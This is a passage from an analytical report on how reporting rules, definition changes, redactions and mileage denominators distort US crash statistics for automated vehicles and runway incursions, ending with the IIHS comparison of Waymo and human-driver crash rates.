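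The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 potentially late reports, equal to about 5% of all the Level 2 reports Tesla had filed by the end of the year. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, which is when the deadline starts to run. If a faulty module in the car had failed to transmit, a report could arrive long after the crash and still meet the legal deadline. NHTSA also asked about system outages and about allegations that customers had told Tesla of crashes it never reported. The agency wrote to Tesla again on October 10, 2025, and does not appear to have announced a finding as of late 2026.

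A batch of late reports distorts a trend in two ways. Counting crashes by report date produces a jump in the month the batch arrives. Counting by crash date avoids the jump, but the totals for earlier months are too low until the batch arrives. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash and the date of each report, so users can at least measure the delay.

A company can also report an incident on time but leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but initially left out the dragging.

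In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise had reported the crash, so the omission would not have changed the number of crashes in the data, but it would have misled anyone counting crashes in which the automated system made an injury worse.

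The public may not see such details even when a company reports them. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the crash narrative. Tesla has routinely asked NHTSA to withhold its narratives, and it files most of the Level 2 reports, so outsiders have had no description of most of those crashes. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it will keep reviewing what it can publish.

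Redaction doesn't change the count but makes it harder to check. For example, the Ford report listed telematics as its source, although the driver had reported the crash. The NTSB could spot the discrepancy only because it could read the narrative. Narratives can also help readers match two reports of the same crash, or tell whether the automated car hit something or another driver ran into it.

### Two manufacturers with equal crash rates

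Suppose two manufacturers' fleets drive the same distance on Level 2 systems in a year, on similar roads, and each fleet has 1,000 reportable crashes. In 100 of each fleet's crashes, someone dies or goes to hospital. The other 900 are reportable only because an air bag deployed. Manufacturer A receives crash data from nearly all its cars and reports 90% of both kinds. Manufacturer B relies on customers, lawsuits and news stories, and hears about 60% of the serious crashes but only 10% of the others.

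| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reportable crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious crashes reported | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other crashes reported | 810 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Total reports | 900 | 150 |
| Serious crashes as a share of reports | 10% | 40% |

A ranking by count would make A look six times as dangerous as B. Dividing by miles would not change that ratio, because A and B have the same mileage. If A halved its crashes of both kinds, it would still file 450 reports, three times as many as B.

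A's and B's crashes are equally severe, but B doesn't hear about most of its minor ones. A ranking by severity would therefore reverse the order and make B look far worse, because four in ten of B's reports involve a death or a hospital visit, compared with one in ten of A's. Comparing only serious crashes narrows the gap to 90 reports against 60, but A still appears 50% worse.

If B installed the same telematics as A across its fleet, its reports would rise from 150 to 900 with no change in safety. In a public ranking by count, B would rank worse because it had found out about more of its own crashes, and A could improve its position by collecting less data.

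## Changes in definitions and reporting rules

When a regulator changes what it counts, every company's figures can jump on the same day, whereas better telematics raises a carmaker's crash count gradually. The jump is hard to measure because someone has to count the same events under both rules.

### Runway incursions, counted both ways

On October 1, 2007, the first day of fiscal year 2008, the FAA broadened its definition of a runway incursion. Under the old definition, an aircraft, vehicle or person on the ground had to create a collision hazard, or come too close to an aircraft that was landing, taking off or about to do so. If a pilot strayed onto an empty runway, the FAA logged a "surface incident" instead. The new definition, adopted from ICAO, covers any incorrect presence on a runway's protected area, even with no other aircraft nearby. FAA's *Runway Safety Report* (2008) explains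 that the broader definition would reveal errors that might have led to a collision had another aircraft been there, and would allow comparisons with other countries.

The official total was 370 incursions for fiscal year 2007 and 1,009 for 2008. Anyone who put those two numbers side by side would conclude that incursions had nearly tripled. But in September 2008 GAO, the congressional audit office that later reviewed NASA's pilot survey, gave Congress the FAA's figures for the same nine months under both definitions:

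| Fiscal year 2008 | Old definition | ICAO definition | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October–December 2007 | 94 | 226 | 2.40 |
| January–March 2008 | 93 | 217 | 2.33 |
| April–June 2008 | 108 | 269 | 2.49 |
| Nine months | 293 | 712 | 2.43 |

(The quarters under the old definition add up to 295, two more than the official nine-month total.)

The last column gives a bridging ratio, which is the count under a new rule divided by the count under the old rule for the same events. The ratio changed little from quarter to quarter, which suggests that a single ratio describes the change well. Under the old definition, incursions rose 7%, from 275 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2007 to 293 in the same months a year later. Because traffic fell over that period, the rate per million take-offs and landings rose more, by 10%.

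The FAA also estimated totals for earlier years under the new definition. Its *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) gives 779 for 2005, 816 for 2006 and 892 for 2007, compared with 327, 330 and 370 under the old definition. The new definition therefore accounts for a factor of 2.41 in the apparent 2.7-fold rise from 2007 to 2008, and everything else accounts for a factor of 1.13. That remaining 13% increase may not all reflect greater danger, because the FAA had launched a national runway safety campaign in August 2007 that may have made controllers and pilots quicker to report.

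The most serious incursions, in which aircraft narrowly avoided a collision or came close to one, hardly changed, with 24 in 2007 and 25 in 2008. They met both definitions, so the change could not add to them. Severe events are therefore a useful check on a series whose definition has changed, but only if the severity grades keep their meaning, and the FAA's lower grades did not. Category C covers incursions with ample time or distance to avoid a collision. Under the old definition, the FAA recorded 219 of them from 2005 to 2007, or 73 a year. Under the new one, category C made up 38% of 3,496 incursions from 2005 to 2008, or about 330 a year. The FAA had put the former surface incidents in category D, the lowest grade, so many incursions that used to be in D must have moved up to C. An analyst who followed only category C to avoid the problem would have found a bigger jump than in the total.

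Combining counts made under different definitions can also distort a ranking. GAO's testimony lists the airports with the most incursions since fiscal year 2001. The totals combine seven years under the old definition with most of a year under the new one, which GAO discloses in a note. That partial year accounted for about a quarter of all incursions nationally in the period, so an airport with many harmless surface incidents in 2008 could rank above one with a worse record over the previous seven years.

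When the FAA adopted a wider definition of runway incursion, it could recount earlier incidents using records it already had. Airports with control towers had been reporting all surface incidents, and FAA staff then decided which ones were incursions. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies decide whether a crash qualifies before they file. If NHTSA raises the threshold, companies stop reporting the crashes below it, so the agency cannot count them under the old rule.

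### Four versions of the crash order

NHTSA has issued the order four times. Every version covers a crash only if the automation was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. In the table, a "vulnerable road user" is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

| Version | Crashes to report | Deadlines | When several companies are involved | Likely effect on counts |
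|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, issued June 29, 2021 | ADS and Level 2: death, hospital trip, tow-away, air bag, or involvement of a vulnerable road user. ADS only: every other crash with damage or injury | One day, then an update on day ten; other ADS crashes monthly | Each company files | Starts the series, with several records for some crashes |
| First amendment, in effect August 12, 2021 | No change | No change | No change | None expected |
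| Second amendment, in effect May 15, 2023 | Same outcomes, but failed attempts to switch the system on now count as "engaged" | Five days for tow-aways and air bags with no more serious outcome | Each company files, unless it knows of the crash only from another company's report | Slightly more crashes, slightly fewer duplicates |
| Third amendment, in effect June 16, 2025 | ADS and Level 2: death, hospital trip, air bag, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user. ADS only: tow-aways, and other crashes above a damage threshold, with exceptions | Five days; other ADS crashes monthly | One company files, unless another has materially different information | Fewer crashes of both kinds, far fewer duplicates |

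NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) counted a crash as involving a vulnerable road user if someone alleged that the person had contributed to it by influencing how any of the vehicles drove, even if the person was not hurt or touched. Suppose a car using Level 2 driver assistance brakes for a cyclist and the car behind runs into it, with no injuries, air bag deployments or tow trucks. In 2021, the manufacturer had to report such a crash if it heard about it. Since June 2025 it has not had to, because no vehicle struck the cyclist.

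The August 2021 amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order replaced a PDF form with a web form. *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) states that it does not substantively change which crashes companies must report or what information they must give. An analyst who marked every amendment as a break in the series would therefore be wrong to include this one.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) mostly changed when reports arrive. In *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, a note by two lawyers for companies subject to the order, Walters and Watkins (2023) call the new five-day deadline its most significant change for ADS companies. The industry had wanted this change from early on, and NHTSA (2021) announced the plan in December 2021. The deadline applies to crashes in which a vehicle needed towing or an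 air bag deployed, but nobody went to hospital and no vulnerable road user was involved.

A later deadline should not change the number of crashes in the data, but it does change the mix of report types. Before May 2023, a one-day report could involve a death or just a towed car. After that, one-day reports were fewer and covered more severe crashes on average. In June 2025 the one-day report was eliminated, and deaths moved into the five-day group along with air bag deployments. A count of serious crashes based on one-day reports would therefore have dropped in 2023 and then fallen to zero, without any change in the crashes themselves. The outcomes recorded on the form are a safer guide to severity than the deadline.

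The 2023 definition of "engaged" could add a few crashes to the data. A system now counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on in the 30 seconds before a crash but the car prevented it from activating.

### The damage threshold of June 2025

The June 2025 amendment changed the data the most. Until then, companies had to report every ADS crash they knew of that caused any damage, however minor. Now they must report a crash without one of the more serious outcomes only if it damages property, and normally only if they reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000.

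The company must still report a cheaper crash if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The data therefore still include a crash in which a robotaxi scrapes a pole and does $300 of damage, but no longer include one in which a human driver rolls into the back of a robotaxi at a red light and does the same damage.

NHTSA says it designed these limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS vehicle, because it has found that "fender benders" are less likely to yield information it can act on. The agency accepts that a stationary ADS vehicle can help cause a crash, for instance by stopping in the wrong place, but it still receives reports of the more severe cases.

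Crashes of this kind are a large part of the ADS record. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, January 2026), an NHTSA presentation, covers 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The ADS vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the ADS engaged. Light vehicles, such as cars, accounted for 1,437 of the 1,493 crashes. The most common type of light-vehicle crash was the rear-end crash, and the other driver ran into the ADS vehicle in 97% of those 446 cases. In same-direction sideswipes involving light vehicles, the other vehicle hit the ADS vehicle 94% of the time.

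Those figures show who hit whom but not the repair costs, so they do not give the share of crashes that the threshold removes. That share may be smaller than it looks. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association also known as Auto Innovators, notes that even a small knock can cost more than $1,000 on a modern car, especially one covered in ADS sensors. Rising repair costs will also push more crashes over a threshold fixed in dollars. And because companies estimate the damage themselves, two companies could put the same dent on different sides of the threshold.

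The threshold also changes who appears to be at fault. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 ADS crashes reported under the old rule, another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle in 900 and the ADS vehicle hit something in 100. If a third of the 900 involve no more than $1,000 of damage and no serious outcome, 300 drop out of the data. The other 100 all stay in because of the exceptions. The total falls by 30%, while the share of crashes in which the ADS vehicle hit something rises from 10% to about 14%. A reader could mistake the lower total for safer vehicles and the higher share for worse driving, when only the reporting rule has changed.

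The main crashes lost from the Level 2 data are those in which a car needed towing but no air bag deployed, nobody was taken to hospital and no pedestrian was struck. ADS crashes of this kind must still be reported. This is slightly odd, because Walters and Watkins describe the original complaint as coming from ADS companies, which objected to reporting crashes in which a vehicle needed towing for reasons unrelated to the severity of the impact. NHTSA justifies the difference on the grounds that an ADS has more control over the vehicle.

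It is hard to estimate how many Level 2 crashes dropped out of the data. The Alliance reports that air bags are now the most common reason a crash qualifies, but that finding covers only data from after the change. The effect probably varies by company. A manufacturer whose cars send a signal when an air bag fires may never have heard about many tow-aways. One that relies on customer complaints would have heard about some, and would lose more of its reports.

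### One crash, several records

Before June 2025, a single crash could require reports from several companies, and more than one report from each. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), published with the first ADS data, lists an initial report, a follow-up after ten days and further updates. NHTSA concluded that the overall number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

Suppose a robotaxi's manufacturer, the developer of its driving system and the operator of the fleet all have to report a crash that puts someone in hospital. Under the 2021 rules, each files an initial report and a ten-day update. The crash then takes up six rows in the data file but has only three report numbers, because an update keeps the number of the original report. Under the 2025 rules, the same crash takes up one row if none of the companies has different information and nothing new emerges.

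With 100 crashes like this a year, the number of rows would fall from 600 to 100 when the rules changed. Even if crashes doubled to 200, an analyst who counted rows would see a fall of two thirds. The error also differs between companies, because a company that builds the driving system and runs its own fleet would have produced fewer duplicate rows than a partnership of three firms with the same number of crashes.

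The 2025 version requires a company to update a report only when it learns something materially new about certain items on the form. NHTSA therefore expects far fewer updates, estimating that companies will need to update 9% of their Level 2 reports and 4% of their five-day ADS reports.

The amendment also ended a requirement in earlier versions that companies with no new or updated crashes file a monthly report confirming this. The previous version named about 114 companies, so they could have filed up to 1,368 such reports in a year. These reports would inflate a count of the submissions NHTSA receives, though not a careful count of crashes.

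NHTSA gives matching reports a shared incident number to help users find duplicates. It warns that the number may be missing or wrong if a company leaves out or mistypes details such as the vehicle identification number. Two reports of one crash then look like two crashes. Wiacek's analysts reviewed the reports themselves and counted unique crashes, so their yearly figures should be less prone to this error than a quick count from the download page.

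### New charts and new files

NHTSA changed how it presents the data as well as how it collects them. Its charts now sort crashes by the type of system engaged before the crash, rather than by the system the vehicle was equipped with. The two can differ, since a vehicle equipped with an ADS may be using something else. Companies have also sometimes entered an ADS as Level 2 or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct such entries. Each correction moves a crash from one series to the other without changing the total.

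The charts leave out crashes whose latest report lists the system type as unknown. A chart saved in 2024 and one downloaded in 2026 can therefore show different totals for reasons unrelated to driving.

The data files changed at the same time. Reports filed since June 16, 2025 are in new ADS, Level 2 and "other" files, and older reports are in an archive with the old data fields. The files are split by filing date, not crash date, so if a robotaxi crashed on June 10, 2025 and its operator sent an update in July, the crash could appear in both the archive and the new files. Joining them without checking for matches would count that crash twice. Using only the new files would leave out almost all crashes before June 2025, which could make the problem seem to have begun that summer.

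### Yearly counts of ADS crashes

Wiacek's yearly figures for light vehicles avoid most of these problems because they are counts of unique crashes, and nearly all of the period they cover came before the 2025 amendment took effect.

| Period | Light-vehicle ADS crashes | Average per month | Share with no safety driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2021 | 65 | 11 | 5% |
| 2022 | 148 | 12 | 14% |
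| 2023 | 295 | 25 | 70% |
| 2024 | 495 | 41 | 84% |
| January–June 2025 | 434 | 72 | 89% |

The first and last rows each cover only half a year, so a bar chart of the raw totals makes 2025 look slightly better than 2024. But the average number of crashes per month rose 75% between those two periods and almost sevenfold over the whole series.

Changes to the order cannot explain much of this increase. The damage threshold and the end of routine duplicates took effect only two weeks before the data end, and the 2023 amendment mainly moved deadlines. But the operations that the data describe did change, from mainly testing to mainly driverless services. In late 2021, about 62 of the 65 crashes involved a vehicle with a safety driver, a person on board to take over if needed. By the first half of 2025, that number had fallen to about 48, while crashes with no safety driver had risen from about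 3 to 386. The table does not show whether these vehicles became safer, because it does not account for how much further they drove, which the next section covers.

The trend after June 2025 is less clear. Mengesha and colleagues' total of 537 ADS incidents for 2024 was about 8% higher than Wiacek's, partly because Wiacek's yearly figures leave out trucks and shuttles. If the same gap held in 2025, about 470 of the 1,021 incidents Mengesha and colleagues counted that year came in the first half and about 550 in the second, a further rise of roughly 17%. How much more the underlying number rose depends on how many low-damage crashes companies stopped reporting.

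NHTSA's projections are much higher. In its 2026 request to continue the programme, it expected reports of 5,425 ADS crashes a year (more than five times the 2025 count) and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year. Agencies make such estimates to work out the cost of paperwork, and these allow for several years of growth, so they should not be charted as observations.

The Level 2 estimate is harder to explain. NHTSA says it is consistent with the number of reports it has received under the revised rules, but the NTSB's figures imply that companies filed only about 2,870 Level 2 reports in the four and a half years to the end of 2025. Either reports rose sharply in early 2026 or the two agencies were counting different things.

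### The case for changing the order again

NHTSA received fourteen comments on its request, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order, and many proposed changes, but the agency made none. It repeated that the order provides early warning of defects and was not designed to support "scorecards" that compare technologies.

That purpose explains several of NHTSA's choices. An investigator looking for a defect wants prompt reports of serious or unusual crashes and can ask the company for more detail later. Missing a minor scrape does little harm, and a phone call can clear up a false alarm. NHTSA therefore prefers unverified allegations within days to verified facts within months. A statistician would instead want a fixed reporting threshold, complete reporting above it and a measure of exposure, such as mileage. NHTSA declined to add mileage because the reports are meant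 for finding defects, and it rejected reports of near misses and successful interventions by the automation because of the extra work for companies.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to narrow the order, mainly by ending Level 2 reporting, arguing that the driver remains responsible and that NHTSA has other sources, such as owners' complaints. It also argues that the order has outgrown its original form, and that a programme covering most new cars should go through the normal process for making regulations. By its figures, more than a quarter of 2021 models had Level 2 features, and about half of 2025 models had a version that requires hands on the wheel. The point about growth is fair, but abolishing the reports would end the only federal series of these crashes just as the systems became common. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and kept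 the reporting requirement.

Other commenters wanted continuity or more uniform data. AAMVA, which represents state and provincial motor vehicle agencies in the US and Canada, supported a three-year extension and called the order NHTSA's primary structured means of getting timely, mandatory data. *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026), written on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd, asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics.

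The Alliance also asked NHTSA to drop all ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, including those that must now be reported under the exceptions. That would remove the bias towards crashes in which the ADS vehicle hit something, but it would also exclude minor crashes that the automation may well have caused.

Another of its proposals would shorten the window for engagement from 30 seconds to five, in line with European practice. In Wiacek's data on ADS crashes, the safety driver was in control at the moment of impact in about 39% of crashes in late 2021 but only about 4% by early 2025. A shorter window could therefore remove at most those shares, and probably less, since some drivers take over in the last five seconds. It would have substantially reduced the early counts but would make little difference to a fleet with no drivers on board. The data do not allow a similar estimate for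 Level 2.

NHTSA kept the 30-second window, partly to allow for confusion during a handover between car and driver. It also said that a significant change would make it "difficult to compare reporting trends with prior versions", which is hard to reconcile with its position on scorecards. The agency evidently follows trends in these data and expects others to do so. The same argument would have counted against the damage threshold it introduced a year earlier.

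### The 2026 renewal and the permanent rule

The order has produced five years of data, but its legal basis is not fully settled. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information, and nobody has to respond to a request that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB last approved the collection of crash reports on March 6, 2023, for three years.

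NHTSA opened its request for a renewal to public comment on March 4, 2026, two days before the three-year approval was due to expire. On May 26 it published a second notice asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. NHTSA's files run to May 15, 2026, so reports did not stop, but this does not prove that every company kept filing as before. A dip in any one company's reports that spring would be worth checking. OMB does not appear to have announced a decision as of late 2026.

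The current version of NHTSA's order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so the duty to report will end in April 2028 unless the agency extends the order or finishes a planned permanent regulation. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as it works on that regulation, but it does not appear to have published a proposal as of late 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a separate plan for rules on how automated vehicles must behave on the road and which tests they would have to pass. NHTSA's head hopes to finish those rules before the end of President Trump's term, but they would not settle which crashes companies have to report.

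## Mileage and comparison with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless robotaxis in several US cities. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 16 crashes involving its driverless cars in 2023 and 47 in 2024, leaving out minor contacts that few people would report to the police. Although crashes nearly tripled, the cars drove 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, so crashes per million miles fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18. That fall could be due to chance, because there were so few crashes in 2023.

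Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported the same pattern in Los Angeles, where crashes tripled as the fleet grew but the rate per mile fell. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares news-based counts of automated-vehicle incidents with test mileage in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The count was flat and the rate per million miles declined. The paper attributes the number of incidents to more driving rather than worse safety, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

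### Miles, hours or trips

Road safety researchers usually divide crashes by miles, but dividing by hours or trips can give a different result. If two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one flies one-hour routes and the other eight-hour routes, the long-haul airline looks eight times safer per flight hour. Many airline accidents happen during take-off or landing, and every flight takes off and lands once however long it lasts, so departures are usually the better measure of exposure to these accidents. Flight hours work better for hazards that can arise at any point in the cruise, such as turbulence.

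Robotaxis raise a similar problem because they often drive empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If exactly half were empty, one crash per million miles driven would equal two crashes per million miles with a passenger. Miles driven are the right measure for comparing how well two drivers perform, but a city studying the effect of people switching from their own cars to robotaxis also has to count the empty miles that each trip creates.

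Waymo argues on its safety website that its service would increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, since its crash rates are more than 80% lower than human drivers'. The arithmetic is wrong, because at a rate 82% lower Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk doesn't replace any human driving, so it adds to the expected number of crashes from the first mile.

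### The dispute over mileage reports

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage every month for each location, in a standard form (IIHS, 2026). Teoh and colleagues, who work at IIHS, would also separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

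IIHS argues that without these figures, nobody can tell how often other companies' vehicles crash. It also thinks better crash and mileage data would help NHTSA find defects. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. NHTSA declined, repeating that the order is for finding defects. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) supports part of that reasoning, since it treats monitoring incidents and comparing systems as separate tasks that need different data.

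NHTSA's position is reasonable for a defect that investigators can recognise from a single crash, but weaker for a fault that makes an ordinary kind of crash more common. If a software update doubled a fleet's rate of sideswipes while the fleet also doubled in size, NHTSA would see four times as many sideswipes and could not tell how many came from the update. Reporting mileage should also be a modest burden for robotaxi operators, which track their vehicles anyway, and California already requires companies to report their test mileage. It would be harder for makers of Level 2 cars with limited logging.

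Voluntary publication also creates a selection problem. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Cruise vehicles had been in 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage. A company with a good record has more reason to publish than one with a bad one, so Waymo's rate is a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

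*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing how often vehicles strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio across all human drivers is about one to one. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles, the automated vehicle struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. The ratio was similar without Waymo, at one to seven, but with a very wide margin of error. The method assumes that how often a vehicle is struck depends on its exposure to traffic, not on how it drives. If automated vehicles provoke some of these crashes by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. The ratio also cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often overall than human drivers.

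### What each side counts as a crash

Companies and human drivers report different events, so adjusting for mileage alone does not make their rates comparable. Teoh and colleagues cite a report, filed before the 2025 damage threshold, of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

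Human drivers report a far smaller share of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite a NHTSA study (Blincoe et al., 2023) which found that drivers did not tell police about over half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those that caused injury. Some of these crashes were below the legal threshold for reporting. IIHS notes that drivers also leave crashes unreported to avoid higher insurance premiums.

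Waymo's own paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), covers every real or simulated contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. It warns that police-reported collisions are "not an apt comparison" for these events.

*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) reviewed several early studies that compared automated vehicles with human drivers, and found only two that used compatible definitions of a crash. One of the others compared 21.2 crashes per million miles for Waymo with 0.5 for California drivers, a 42-fold difference. The Waymo figure included contacts that caused no damage. The figure for California drivers came from the state highway patrol's database, which missed some crashes and left out local streets, where much of the testing took place. Another study counted all crashes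 for both groups, using cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars to record those of human drivers. It found 8.8 crashes per million miles for Google's vehicles and 20.2 for human drivers.

The units can differ as well. When two human drivers collide, police records contain one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both vehicles' miles are in the denominator. A robotaxi company usually has only one of its own vehicles in each crash. Waymo's website gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it should.

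### Making the two records comparable

Researchers have four main ways to deal with the difference in reporting.

**Adding unreported human crashes.** If 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, correcting the recorded rate means dividing it by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), written by Waymo employees, uses corrections of this kind. The correction and its potential error are much larger for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's site gives the unreported share of these crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same study. The second figure may be a typing error, but it would multiply the recorded rate by 3.3 instead of 2.5.

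The method also applies a national average to individual cities, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. Teoh and colleagues point out that the method assumes the crashes people fail to report resemble the minor contacts that robotaxi companies do report. The national estimate draws partly on a telephone survey, and someone who nudged a bumper while parking may not think of it as a crash.

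Counting only severe outcomes makes crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers easier to compare. Police are more likely to hear of a crash if an air bag fires or someone is badly hurt, and the data for both groups record these outcomes in similar ways. But severe crashes are rare, so a fleet needs many more miles before a difference shows up. A good record on severe crashes is also weak evidence of a good record on minor ones.

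Some outcomes that seem objective, such as towing, are unsuitable for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle and 159 in which it took the other vehicle. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since automated vehicles are often stationary when another car hits them. Companies tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, even after a minor collision.

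Insurers hear about many crashes that the police do not. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer.

A liability claim requires another party to seek compensation. Scanlon and colleagues explain that crashes in which nobody is held liable are missing from both the automated and the human data, so the result covers only harm that others blame on the driver. Insurers also seldom measure mileage directly and have to estimate it. Few outside researchers can obtain the claims data to check the results.

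Researchers can read each company's description of a crash and judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported it. This adjusts for both the legal reporting threshold and people's reluctance to report. However, the judgements are subjective, often rely on vague or partly redacted text, and take a lot of work.

### The IIHS study of 977 incidents

Teoh and colleagues read the narratives. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that did not happen on a public road, were not real crashes or happened under manual control, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. That left 736 incidents.

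For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on the side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and treated all 159, or 22%, as possibly police-reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

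The comparison data for human drivers combined police-reported crashes from California, Arizona and Texas with federal estimates of the miles people drove in the same urban areas. The data excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
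| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result is based on two crashes and is consistent with a Waymo rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's miles were split differently among the cities than human drivers' miles, but adjusting for this hardly changes the overall result. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles gives a human rate of 3.84 per million miles and a reduction of 67%.

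The crash rates for human drivers also have problems. In Phoenix, police-reported crashes fell by 1% from 2023 to 2024, but the crash rate per mile rose by 22% because the federal estimate of miles driven fell by 18%. In San Francisco, the mileage estimate rose by 29% and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage, but found that this did not affect their conclusions. Arizona also requires drivers to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in the other two states, which probably raises the human rate in Phoenix. The San Francisco area in the study includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate.

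The researchers checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which they found in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They suggest that the true share of crashes reported to police may be lower than 22%, which would make their method conservative. But 16% of the 577 "no" cases is about 92 crashes, and adding those with police involvement from the other two groups brings the total to about 180, or 24%. This does not show that the coding was conservative, though it does not prove that it was too lenient either, because police may attend a robotaxi crash without filing a report.

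Jang had a language model code the narratives with a similar question and got 27% on a comparable set of crashes, against 22% for IIHS. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.59 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate. In Jang's tests, the model's labels also depended on how the companies worded the narratives. Of 112 crashes in which an air bag had deployed, the model labelled 20 as not reportable, and none of those narratives mentioned the air bag. IIHS avoided that mistake by using the separate air bag entry in the data. Adding or removing irrelevant details changed the model's label in about 18% of cases.

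### How far the threshold moves the result

Readers can use the IIHS tables to recalculate Waymo's rate with different thresholds. The sample contained 372 contacts involving driverless Waymo vehicles on public roads before the researchers judged severity.

| Waymo events counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every reported contact | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
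| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Every row uses the same cars, miles and human benchmark. An analyst who divided all reported contacts by mileage would conclude that Waymo's cars crash almost twice as often as human drivers. The opposite conclusion depends on excluding most of those contacts.

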